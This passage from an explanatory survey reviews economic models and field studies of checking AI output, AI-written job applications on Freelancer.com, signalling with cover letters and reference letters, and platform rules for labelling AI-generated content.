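If the vendor kept its test, customers would benefit from the cheaper trials. But every customer would then run a trial after a pass, so the test would no longer lead any of them to adopt an unsuitable tool. It would bring in 0.10 and cost 0.10. The vendor does better to drop the test and rely on the few customers who discover a suitable tool for themselves. Customers then run twice as many trials as before, but far fewer of them find out whether the tool suits them, and the vendor is also worse off.

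Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that dropping the test is the best possible response here, and that this holds under small differences in how sure customers need to be. The result concerns averages over customers with different trial costs. A customer who can run trials almost for free learns the truth with or without the test.

The result also depends on the test being expensive. With these tools, it holds only if the multiplier, here 2.5, is between 2 and 3.6 and the highest trial cost starts within a certain range. If the multiplier is 0.5 and the highest trial cost falls from 0.67 to 0.5, the vendor makes its test stricter, which raises the belief after a pass from 50% to 63%. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast their model with an earlier one by Matysková and Montes, in which disclosure costs the sender nothing and receivers can choose how much to learn. In that earlier model, if the question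 and the decision are both yes-or-no, lowering the cost of learning never hurts the receiver.

### When users stop checking

A user may skip a check even if the AI has no strategy. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a reader who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. If a correct paper is worth V, trusting a wrong one does harm D and verifying takes effort c, then verifying is best when the probability that the paper is correct is between c/V and 1 − c/D.

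With V = 1 and D = 2, as in the accept-or-reject example, and a verification cost of 0.1, the reader verifies papers that are between 10% and 95% likely to be correct. If the papers' reliability rises from 94% to 96%, she sensibly stops verifying, but the share of errors among the papers she relies on rises from 0 to 4%. If verification costs more than 2/3, she never verifies.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI without checking, or delegate it and choose how much effort to put into checking. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Her payoff is 8 for success and −6 for failure. Doing the task herself lowers her payoff by 5(1 − β), where β is her efficiency.

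If she delegates without checking, the lower success rate costs her 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. This is worthwhile if doing the task by hand would cost her more than 1.4, which is the case when β is below 0.72. An effort of s spent on checking costs her s and finds a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where α is her skill at checking. A worker below the efficiency cut-off checks only if α is above

20/(77 + 70β).

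For a worker with β = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.18. Her employer has more at stake than she does, gaining 14 from a success and losing 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of her effort costs. The AI leaves the employer worse off until her skill reaches about 0.37. When her skill is between about 0.18 and 0.37, she checks, but too little for her employer to benefit from the AI.

A more accurate AI can lower a worker's success rate. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the efficiency cut-off moves from 0.72 to 0.86. A worker with β = 0.8 who is poor at checking then switches from doing the task herself to delegating it unchecked, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

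Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model using data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases. The clinician got 17 entirely right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. The clinician spent 32% less time per case with the AI. This fits the model's account of over-delegation, but a difference of two cases is weak evidence, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test.

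### Whether a whole population can stop checking

If people publish what an AI tells them and developers train later models on it, each user's checking affects everyone else. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a person can find out a fact at cost c, ask a model that is right with probability a, or ask the model and check its answer at cost c_v. If the check shows that the answer is wrong, the person then finds out the fact at cost c. A correct belief is worth 1, so the payoffs are 1 − c, a, and 1 − c_v − (1 − a)c.

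Checking can last if its cost, c_v, is below c(1 − c), which is 0.24 when c = 0.4. If c_v is 0.12, the population typically settles into a mix of people who check and people who only ask. The model is right 80% of the time, and both groups get a payoff of 0.8. If c_v is above 0.24, the checkers disappear and some people go back to finding things out for themselves. The model is right only 60% of the time, and everyone gets 0.6, the same as without the model.

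In this model, a population can't rely on unchecked answers forever, because the answers' accuracy would fall until checking or independent learning became more worthwhile. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) assumes instead that checking is more useful when one's neighbours also check. As long as this effect is not too strong, there is only one equilibrium, so the population can't suddenly switch from checking to not checking. But a decline in effort still spreads between neighbours. For example, if each person's effort equals their own motivation plus half their neighbours' average effort, a one-unit drop in everyone's motivation lowers everyone's effort by two units.

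Checking also becomes less useful if the AI has shaped the sources that people check against. *AI-Augmented Research* considers a summary that reports the majority answer among papers, where every AI-written paper repeats the AI's answer. If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the summary is reliable while AI-written papers make up less than 37.5% of the total, but above that share it is right only when the AI's answer is right.

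Hila is more pessimistic about checking and treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user does better by delegating without checking, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if everyone checked. In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore that nobody checks. Hila assumes this ranking of payoffs and doesn't derive it from costs or error rates.

Hila's conclusion differs from that of *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* mainly because of who is harmed by errors. In that paper's model, a person who believes a wrong answer is harmed directly, whereas an employee who passes on an unchecked report may never be, because the harm falls on colleagues or customers. Hila argues that institutions can change these incentives with audits, penalties and rules about disclosing sources. Hila expects the habit of not checking to become unstable even without these measures if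 undetected errors pile up and nobody can tell careful work from careless work.

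## AI-written job applications

An employer who posted a small coding job on Freelancer.com in 2021 or 2022 received about 29 applications. By 2024 the number had more than doubled, and checking every applicant's claims would have taken longer than some of the jobs. Cover letters used to give employers some help, because a letter that addressed the details of a job showed that the applicant had put effort into it, but a language model can now write such a letter in seconds.

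An applicant can send a generic letter to a hundred employers, but tailoring a letter takes extra time for each job. A tailored letter can therefore signal ability, as education does in Spence's model, if able applicants find it easier to see what a job involves. It can also signal interest, if applicants who want the job more, or who expect to do well in it, are willing to spend more time. The effort need not be large. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that before ChatGPT existed, applicants on Freelancer.com spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a post and writing their proposal.

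### A reference letter that becomes cheap

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which making letters easier to write hurts the writer. A student is equally likely to be strong or typical, and the professor knows which. Writing a strong letter subtracts 4 from her payoff, and writing a weak one subtracts nothing. As in the accept-or-reject example, an employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. A strong letter therefore takes the same amount from her payoff for either student, but she has more to gain by writing it for the strong one.

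In the informative equilibrium, she writes strong letters for all strong students and half of typical ones. A strong letter then means a 2/3 chance that the student is strong, so the employer is indifferent and can randomise. It hires with probability 2/3, which gives the professor 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0 from a strong letter for a typical student, the same as from a weak letter. Her average payoff is

1/2 × (10 × 2/3 − 4) = 4/3.

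Suppose AI reduces the cost of a strong letter to 1. The professor still writes one for half of typical students, but the employer now hires with probability only 1/6, because 6 × 1/6 = 1. Her average payoff falls to 1/2 × (10 × 1/6 − 1) = 1/3. The same calculation works for other costs:

| Cost of a strong letter | Typical students who get one | Chance that it leads to a job | Professor's average payoff | Employer's average payoff |
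|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 6 | none | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | none | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The professor would do best if a strong letter cost 6, the lowest cost at which she gains nothing by writing one for a typical student. The employer loses nothing when the cost falls from 4 to 1, since the letters were already too unreliable to benefit it. Strong students lose the most, as their chance of a job falls from 2/3 to 1/6. The professor would gain by giving up the AI if she could prove she had done so, but the employer sees only the letter.

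### Two rules for interpreting an unexpected letter

Immorlica and colleagues point out that the game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the professor writes only weak letters and the employer never hires. Refusing to hire after a strong letter is the employer's best response only if it thinks the chance that the student is strong is at most 2/3. It could, for example, ignore the letter and keep its original estimate of 1/2. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief because the professor never sends a strong letter.

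In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a refinement called the *intuitive criterion*. For each unexpected message, the receiver rules out any type that would do worse by sending it than by following the equilibrium, even if the receiver responded in the way that type likes best. If some remaining type would then be sure to gain by sending the message, the equilibrium fails. In the first accept-or-reject example, this eliminates the equilibrium in which nobody checks, because a sender with a bad output would lose more from a check than it would gain from acceptance.

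The intuitive criterion doesn't eliminate babbling when a strong letter costs 4. If the letter were certain to get a typical student hired, the professor would gain 6 − 4 = 2, so the employer can't rule out that the student is typical. The criterion eliminates babbling only when the letter costs between 6 and 10.

A stricter refinement, *D1*, compares how favourable the receiver's response would have to be for each type to gain. If writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4, she gains by writing one for a typical student only if the chance of hiring is above 4/6, or 67%. For a strong student, the chance need only be above 4/10, or 40%. Any response that would make the letter worth writing for a typical student would also make it worth writing for a strong one, but the reverse isn't true. D1 therefore requires an employer who sees the letter to believe that the student is strong.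 The employer would then hire, so the professor would write the letter and the babbling equilibrium fails.

At a cost of 1, the thresholds are 17% and 10%, and babbling fails for the same reason. The informative equilibrium survives because both kinds of letter occur in it, so neither is unexpected. D1 is demanding because the employer has to compare two thresholds for a letter it has never seen.

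### What changed on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. Each application contains a short proposal and a bid, the price the worker asks. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether they showed an understanding of the specific job. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from another application got no credit for tailoring. In a small sample, the model's scores matched a person's at least as closely as two people's scores matched each other.

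Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26. Bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. The same worker tended to score higher on applications they spent longer on, and higher scores predicted that a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

After March 2024, a standard deviation in score was worth about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so the value of a single point fell further, from about $9.20 to $3.30. The abstract says that employers no longer had a high willingness to pay for tailoring, which is fair, but the effect was still clearly above zero. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

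This is a comparison over time, and other things changed along with the letters. For example, AI may have altered which jobs employers posted and how productive workers were. Galdin and Silbert used a simulation to isolate the effect of losing the signal.

### A simulated market without letters

The simulation uses a model in which able workers find it less costly to put effort into an application. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to the data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals, so that employers could judge workers only by their bids and visible characteristics such as reputation. The results were:

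| Outcome | Change without written signals |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gains | −4% |
| Employers' total gains | up by less than 1% |

Able workers lose partly because their costs of doing a job tend to be higher, which makes it harder for them to compete on price. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

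The figures of 19% and 14% come from a simulation, not from observed changes in who got hired. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight. The researchers also didn't measure ability directly. They inferred it from each worker's bid and the time spent on the application, assuming that workers behaved as the model predicts. If some workers spent longer because they were keener, the model would count part of their interest as ability. The link between scores and successful jobs suggests that the proposals contained information about performance, but it doesn't show how much of the inferred ability was really interest.

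### The arrival of one writing tool

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) compared workers with and without access to the tool, using a sample of 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a proposal matched those in the job post.

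Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, with larger gains for workers who had previously tailored their letters less. Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2%, but Cui and colleagues say this result is not robust.

The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch. It fell for proposals written both with and without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell them apart. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired in the same fields.

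The evidence that the tool improved tailoring comes from comparing workers with and without access. The evidence that it caused the 52% fall is weaker because it comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch. Other AI tools may have contributed to the fall, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch and workers used the platform's tool for only 17% of proposals. The timing still suggests that the platform's tool mattered.

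Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, bids or wages, whereas wages and hiring both fell in the simulation. The two results are compatible because the study covered the first five months of a tool that only some workers had, while the simulation modelled a market with no written signal at all. A 1.5% fall in hiring would also be hard to detect. Still, the observed data don't directly support the simulated losses.

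### When AI makes a pitch more informative

AI doesn't necessarily make writing less informative. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models the quality of a pitch as the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, any boost from AI, and random noise. In equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so what the receiver learns depends on how the boost is related to expertise.

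Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the receiver's average squared error in estimating expertise is 0.5. Now suppose that AI gives each sender a boost with a variance of 0.25:

| Correlation between AI boost and expertise | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| +0.5 | 0.43 |

An unrelated boost acts as extra noise. If the boost is sufficiently larger for experts than for other people, the gap between their pitches widens and the receiver learns more. With these numbers, this happens when the correlation is above about 0.22. In principle, AI could also help the receiver by boosting novices so much that their pitches were reliably better than experts'. The receiver could then treat a poor pitch as a sign of expertise.

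Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. AI seemed to help the less expert writers slightly more than the experts, although the evidence was weak (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts more, and evaluators became more accurate.

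This second result is hard to reconcile with the finding that proposals became less informative on Freelancer.com, where many workers live in countries in which English is not the majority language. Employers there may have been looking for something else. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers valued evidence of tailoring but had no measurable willingness to pay for clear English, a professional tone, or mentions of relevant skills and experience. AI may both help an expert with poor English explain what she knows and let anyone appear to have thought about a job.

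### When AI help has a price

These studies treat the cost of AI help as given, but the companies that sell it choose their prices. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that a subscription fee can determine whether able and weak applicants separate or pool. Vaccari uses the D1 criterion to restrict employers' beliefs about letters they don't expect.

Suppose 80% of applicants are able. An applicant's reward is the probability the employer assigns to her being able, so it is 1 if the employer is certain she is. Raising a letter's quality by one unit by hand takes effort of 3 for a weak applicant and 2 for an able one, on the same scale as the reward. With an AI subscription, it takes editing effort of only 1 for a weak applicant and 0.5 for an able one. The subscription has a fixed fee and no charge for use, and the employer can't see who has one.

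| Subscription fee | Outcome | Quality of able applicants' letters | Able applicant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Types separate, and able applicants use AI | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Types separate, and able applicants use AI | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | Types pool, and only weak applicants use AI | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 44% of weak applicants join the pool, using AI | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | Types separate, and nobody uses AI | 0.33 | 0.33 |

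In this example, employers can tell able applicants from weak ones when the AI subscription fee is very low or very high, but not when it is in between. Using AI saves weak applicants more effort, so they subscribe at a lower letter quality than able applicants do. With a fee of 0.5, weak applicants subscribe once the letter's quality reaches 0.25, while able applicants write by hand until it reaches 0.33.

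Suppose everyone sends a letter of quality 0.25. Improving it slightly costs an able applicant 2 per unit of quality, but costs a weak applicant who already subscribes only 1. Under D1, the employer should therefore attribute a slightly better letter to a weak applicant. An able applicant can prove her ability only with a quality above 0.5. This would cost her at least another 0.25, and she would gain only 0.2 from raising the employer's belief that she is able from 80% to certainty, so she keeps sending the same letter as everyone else. Separation also survives D1 at this fee, but both types prefer pooling, and Vaccari assumes that they pool.

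Usage charges, by contrast, would separate the types if they exceeded 1 per unit of AI-assisted quality. A weak applicant using AI would then face a higher cost per unit than an able applicant writing without AI, and the able applicant's advantage would grow as the letter improved.

A single provider may prefer a price that leads to pooling, because weak applicants are then its customers. Vaccari finds that competition between two providers with identical tools can remove the fee and bring the usage price down to the cost of computing, which leads to separation. But a second provider that expects to earn nothing after entering won't pay to develop the tool.

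Separation can also be wasteful, even though employers learn exactly who is able. In the example, free AI triples the quality an able applicant needs to set herself apart, from 0.33 to 1. She still gains because each unit of quality costs her much less to produce, but Vaccari shows that the extra production can cost more than AI saves.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar conclusion about early-career work, which builds skills as well as signalling them. In their model, workers buy AI output by the unit and submit it as their own. In the equilibrium they focus on, employers can still tell all types apart. When AI is cheap, the least able workers buy everything they submit, those in the middle do some of the work themselves, and the most able buy nothing. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they did before, because everyone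 below them is submitting more.

Types also separate in Vaccari's model if there is no subscription fee. However, everyone who buys AI output pays the same price for another unit, so separation among buyers is fragile. Cetemen and Ozdenoren select the separating equilibrium by assuming a small difference in how well workers of different ability use AI. If the submitted work has no value of its own, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from access to AI in this equilibrium, and any overall gain goes to the companies that sell AI.

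### What employers can use instead

Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on work histories after the writing tool arrived. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation score rose by 22%. Reputation may be a poor replacement for a letter, even though it is harder to fake. In Galdin and Silbert's model, workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

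Employers can also ask for evidence that AI can't easily produce. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators' demand for costly information, such as background checks, was 6% to 9% higher when writers had access to ChatGPT. In Vaccari's model, a long enough supervised work trial always separates able applicants from weak ones. A smaller increase in testing can backfire, because the AI provider may change its prices to serve weak applicants instead of able ones, which leads to pooling.

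Employers can also have an AI conduct a structured interview. *Better Together* (2025) describes one that takes 30 to 40 minutes, which only about a quarter of invited applicants completed. An interview that long may restore some of the signal of interest that letters used to provide, but it will also put off good applicants who are short of time.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that automated evaluators prefer some models' letters regardless of the candidate's quality. Using such an evaluator to score the letters can therefore make an applicant's score depend partly on which tool she used.

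Platforms can also sell a signal directly. *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* (LaMontagne) describes two field experiments on online job platforms by Parasurama, Filippas, Horton and Urraca. One platform had a free setting for workers to show how much time they had available, and 89% of them claimed at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were. The researchers then tested an "Available Now" badge, which cost about $0.30 a week, with 84,425 employers and 243,126 workers. Employers who could see the badge signed about 2.6% more contracts than those who couldn't.

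Almost anyone can afford thirty cents, so the badge must work because its value differs between workers, as with the professor's letter. Workers too busy to accept new work gain little from extra invitations.

In the other experiment, workers could bid for a place at the top of an employer's list. This raised their chance of being hired by 41%, but only a fifth of the increase came from a label showing that the worker had paid. The rest came from the better position, which would attract attention even if it conveyed nothing about the worker.

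### Able applicants and poor writers

AI could make hiring fairer if cover letters mainly rewarded good writing, but less fair if they mainly revealed ability. The evidence that AI improves weaker letters is fairly consistent. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two field experiments on cover letters. The largest improvements were among applicants whose letters had been worse, which Cui and colleagues also found.

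However, better letters did not bring those applicants more interviews. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to AI mainly improving standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Callbacks did rise slightly on Freelancer.com, but this result is too uncertain to be strong evidence. The rise also reflects an advantage over workers without the tool, which would shrink as more people got access.

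Experts from non-English-speaking countries are the clearest case of a group that benefits. They are able people for whom writing was an obstacle, and their expertise became easier to recognise in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments. Galdin and Silbert's simulation suggests that a different group, workers whose inferred ability is low, would gain jobs at the expense of more able workers.

Able newcomers probably have the most to lose, because they had little except the cover letter to set them apart, and employers now rely more on work histories. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applicants who had never been hired on the platform was 71% before ChatGPT and 84% afterwards.

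Careful writing may still help a little. Most workers who used the platform's tool sent its drafts with few or no changes, but those who had written better letters before tended to spend longer editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation more time editing, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 0.44% for AI-assisted applications. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the increase. If it did, employers were still responding to effort, though they couldn't see how the letter had been written.

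## Disclosure of AI-generated content on platforms

Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't see which applicants had used the platform's writing tool. Some content platforms try to give users this kind of information by requiring people to label the AI-generated content they post. Meta and YouTube have had such rules since 2024, while X, Reddit and Bluesky have not adopted them. A creator can easily leave out the label, and the software that looks for unlabelled AI content makes mistakes.

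Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal*, ask when a disclosure rule pays for the platform. Their game has three stages:

1. The platform decides whether to require disclosure and, if so, sets a penalty for breaking the rule.
2. Each creator makes a post by hand or with AI. Under the rule, a creator who uses AI also chooses whether to disclose it.
3. Viewers see the post and any label, including labels that the platform's detector adds, and respond.

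Wu and colleagues solve for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's choice is the best one from that point on. They find it by working backwards from the viewers' choices.

### What a creator earns

The example below uses the values behind the paper's figures, plus a cost for AI content. A handmade post brings in revenue of 1 and costs 0.5 to make. An AI post costs 0.15 and brings in v, its quality, if it carries no label. The platform keeps 30% of revenue. Creators differ in how well their audiences accept AI. A labelled AI post brings in only fv, where f is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators. The detector catches 60% of unlabelled AI posts. If it catches a creator breaking the disclosure rule, revenue falls further, to 0.8fv, and the creator also loses a penalty p. The creator's payoffs are:

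- handmade: 0.7 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.2
- AI, no disclosure rule: 0.7 × (0.6fv + 0.4v) − 0.15
- AI, disclosed: 0.7 × fv − 0.15
- AI, concealed: 0.7 × [0.6 × (0.8fv − p) + 0.4v] − 0.15

A creator therefore prefers AI whenever an AI-generated post brings in at least half the revenue of a handmade one, because the lower cost makes up the difference. When a creator switches to AI, the platform saves nothing and loses its share of the revenue the creator gives up.

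| AI quality v | Creators using AI, detector only | Average revenue, detector only | Creators using AI, disclosure rule | Average revenue, disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 28% | 0.88 | 17% | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 0.78 | 38% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 83% | 0.79 | 50% | 0.88 |
| 1.25 | 100% | 0.88 | 60% | 0.93 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 1.12 | 84% | 1.05 |

### Better AI, lower profit

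With a detector alone, profit, which is 30% of average revenue, falls by about a tenth as AI quality rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The 28% of creators who already used AI bring in about 0.18 more each. But another 35% switch from handmade posts to AI, and their average revenue drops from 1 to 0.58, which outweighs the gains. Once nearly everyone has switched, further improvements in AI raise profit.

More accurate detection can also reduce profit. At a quality of 1.6, every creator uses AI. A post brings in 1.6 if the detector misses it and 0.8 on average if it gets a label. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 65% doesn't change any creator's choice. It only adds labels, so average revenue falls from 1.12 to 1.08. At a quality of 0.8, the same improvement would help the platform, because some creators with sceptical audiences would go back to making posts by hand. Chen, Ke and Shin (2025) also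 found that the most accurate detector isn't always best for a platform.

### When requiring disclosure pays

If the penalty is high enough to stop concealment, every AI post carries a label, as it would with a perfect detector. At a quality of 1, the penalty needed is about 0.23. The share of creators using AI then falls from 83% to half, and the platform's profit rises by about 11%.

The best penalty grows with AI quality up to 1.3. Above that, the platform tolerates some concealment, because creators who would otherwise disclose to a sceptical audience bring in more when the detector misses them. By a quality of 1.37, the platform does better to drop the rule altogether. The range in which the rule pays depends on how much AI saves:

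| Cost saving, as a share of what a creator keeps from a handmade post | AI quality at which the rule pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 50% (the example) | 0.5 to 1.37 |
| 70% | 0.3 to 1.13 |

Wu and colleagues' proof shows that the disclosure rule becomes beneficial as soon as anyone uses AI, and at a quality of 1 it is beneficial at every cost saving in the table. Their summary of this result, that disclosure is beneficial only if AI's quality and cost advantage are both intermediate, is a little too simple.

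The rule always makes creators as a group worse off. In the example with a quality of 1, their average payoff falls from 0.35 to 0.29, a loss larger than the platform's gain. Viewers see fewer undetected AI posts, but when AI content is better than handmade content, the rule can lower the average quality of what they see.

### Viewers who don't draw conclusions

The model resembles a signalling game in that the creator knows how the post was made and the viewer doesn't, but its viewers have no beliefs to update. They apply fixed discounts to labelled posts and none to unlabelled ones. At a quality of 1.6 with no disclosure rule, every unlabelled post comes from an AI, yet viewers still respond as if a person had made it.

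Suppose viewers instead worked out how likely an unlabelled post was to be AI-generated. At a quality of 1.6, they would discount every post, labelled or not, and average revenue would be 0.8 whether the detector caught 60% or 65%. Better detection would no longer do harm, because the harm came from fooling fewer people. Profit would still fall as AI improved. Even in the best equilibrium, average revenue would drop from 0.87 to 0.72 as quality rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

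The case for disclosure would also be stronger. At a quality of 1, average revenue without the rule would be at most 0.65, compared with 0.79 when viewers are naive. A fully enforced rule would still bring in 0.88, because viewers could trust that an unlabelled post was handmade.

### Moderation as part of a signalling game

Ng and Taylor (2025) model viewers' beliefs in *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms*. Suppose a video creator is paid to recommend products, 40% of which are good. Persuading a viewer to buy is worth 1 to the creator, whether or not the product is good, and joining the platform costs 0.1. The creator joins, learns whether the product is good and makes a claim about it. A moderator inspects a fixed share of claims and deletes those it finds to be false. The viewer buys if they believe the product is at least 50% likely to be good.

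If creators lose nothing by making a claim, those with bad products also say "good", since having the claim deleted leaves them no worse off than admitting the product is bad. If the moderator inspects half of all claims, 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 57% of the surviving ones are true, so the viewer buys. The viewer learns only from the moderator's deletions, since all creators make the same claim. Creators with nothing to lose will be honest only if the moderator catches every lie.

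Moderation achieves more if creators can also put visible effort into a video. When the moderator inspects half of claims, a false claim succeeds half the time, so an effort of 0.5 is enough to make lying unprofitable. Creators with good products put in that effort and keep 0.5. Without moderation, they would need an effort of 1 to prove their honesty, which would leave nothing to cover the cost of joining. In this example, creators join and tell the truth only if the moderator inspects more than a quarter of claims. If the moderator misjudges 20% of the claims it inspects, that minimum rises to about 42%.

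Ng and Taylor solve this signalling game with perfect Bayesian equilibrium and the intuitive criterion, which selects the lowest effort that deters lying. More moderation lowers that effort, so if viewers enjoy well-made videos, the best policy may be to inspect only some claims even when inspection is free.

AI weakens the signal by making effort easier to fake, as it did with cover letters. Suppose AI halves the cost of effort, and viewers recognise and ignore 40% of AI-made videos. A liar using AI then escapes both inspection and recognition 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, so deterring lies requires an effort that costs at least 0.3 with AI, or 0.6 by hand. Honest creators still work by hand because they have more to lose from being ignored, but they must now spend 0.6 instead of 0.5. The moderator could lower this to 0.5 again by inspecting 58% of claims.

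### Tags and pay

*Transparent Tagging for Strategic Social Nudges on User-Generated Misinformation* (Yang, Li and Zhu, 2024) models a platform that leaves posts up but tags them as real or fake. The platform commits to a tagging policy, and a content provider who wants positive comments then chooses how much effort to put into accuracy. Users can't see this effort, so they use the tag to estimate how likely the post is to be authentic and comment accordingly.

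Yang and colleagues find that the platform does best to publish exactly what its detector reports, even though the detector makes errors. Those errors can still greatly reduce the share of posts that are authentic. If making a share λ of posts authentic costs the provider λ², a provider facing a perfect detector makes half of its posts authentic. That share falls to 30% if the detector misjudges 10% of real posts and 10% of fake ones, and to 4% if it misjudges 20% of each. When the error rate is above about 21%, the provider makes no effort to produce authentic posts. Users trust a "real" tag less when few posts are authentic, which further reduces the provider's reason to make them so.

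Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a payment scheme that needs neither labels nor detectors. In the model, creators can make the kind of content they prefer at a cost, or have AI produce something at random for free. AI produces some genres much more often than others. Suppose that audiences split evenly between two genres, but 80% of AI posts fall into one of them. If everyone uses AI, a post in the neglected genre can earn twice as much as one in the crowded genre. The platform can add a bonus for undersupplied genres to make it worthwhile to create such posts by hand. The bonus depends on a post's genre, not on how it was made, so an AI post that happens to fall into the neglected genre earns it too.

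| Model | What viewers can't see | Do viewers update beliefs? | Solution concept | Signalling game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whether the creator used AI | No | Subgame perfect equilibrium | No |
| Ng and Taylor | Whether the claim is true | Yes | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium with the intuitive criterion | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | The provider's effort and the post's accuracy | Yes | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | No, Bayesian persuasion with hidden effort |
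| Chaimanowong | Whether the creator used AI | No | Mean field equilibrium | No |

In a *mean field equilibrium*, each creator is too small to affect the overall mix of content and responds only to that mix, which results from all the creators' choices.

### How audiences respond to labels

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 adults in the UK a real news article about protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E. Participants chose whether to sign up for the outlet's newsletter and then said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

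| Image shown | Thought it was AI-generated | Signed up for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, with agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the participants who saw the label, which stated that DALL·E had made the image, later said the image was not AI-generated. Neither the AI image nor the label had a statistically significant effect on sign-ups, but the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

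People's beliefs about the image predicted sign-ups much better than which image they had seen. Sign-ups were about 10 percentage points lower among those who thought it was AI-generated, including those who had seen the real photograph. Among people with the same belief, the actual image made little difference. Adena and colleagues conclude that AI images raise demand when they go unnoticed and lower it when people recognise them. But their comparison is between people who mistook an AI image for a photograph and people who mistook a photograph for an AI image, so it mostly measures the effect of belief.

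The experiment didn't assign beliefs about AI use at random, and people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI. When the researchers used only the variation in belief caused by the label, the estimated effect of belief on sign-ups was too imprecise to interpret. The estimated effect on the outlet's perceived quality was negative and statistically significant.

These results fit poorly with two assumptions in Wu and colleagues' model. Viewers did not simply trust unlabelled images, since nearly half suspected that a real photograph was AI-generated. The average response to the label was also mild. Sign-ups after the labelled AI image were 95% of those after the credited photograph, whereas the average audience in the model halves the value of a labelled post. Labels on other content may provoke stronger reactions. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people were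 sceptical of AI-labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a person.

Findings also differ on whether people infer anything from a missing label. Ng and Taylor cite work by Pennycook and colleagues (2020) showing that moderation can make undetected misinformation more believable. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels that found no such effect.

### What EU law requires

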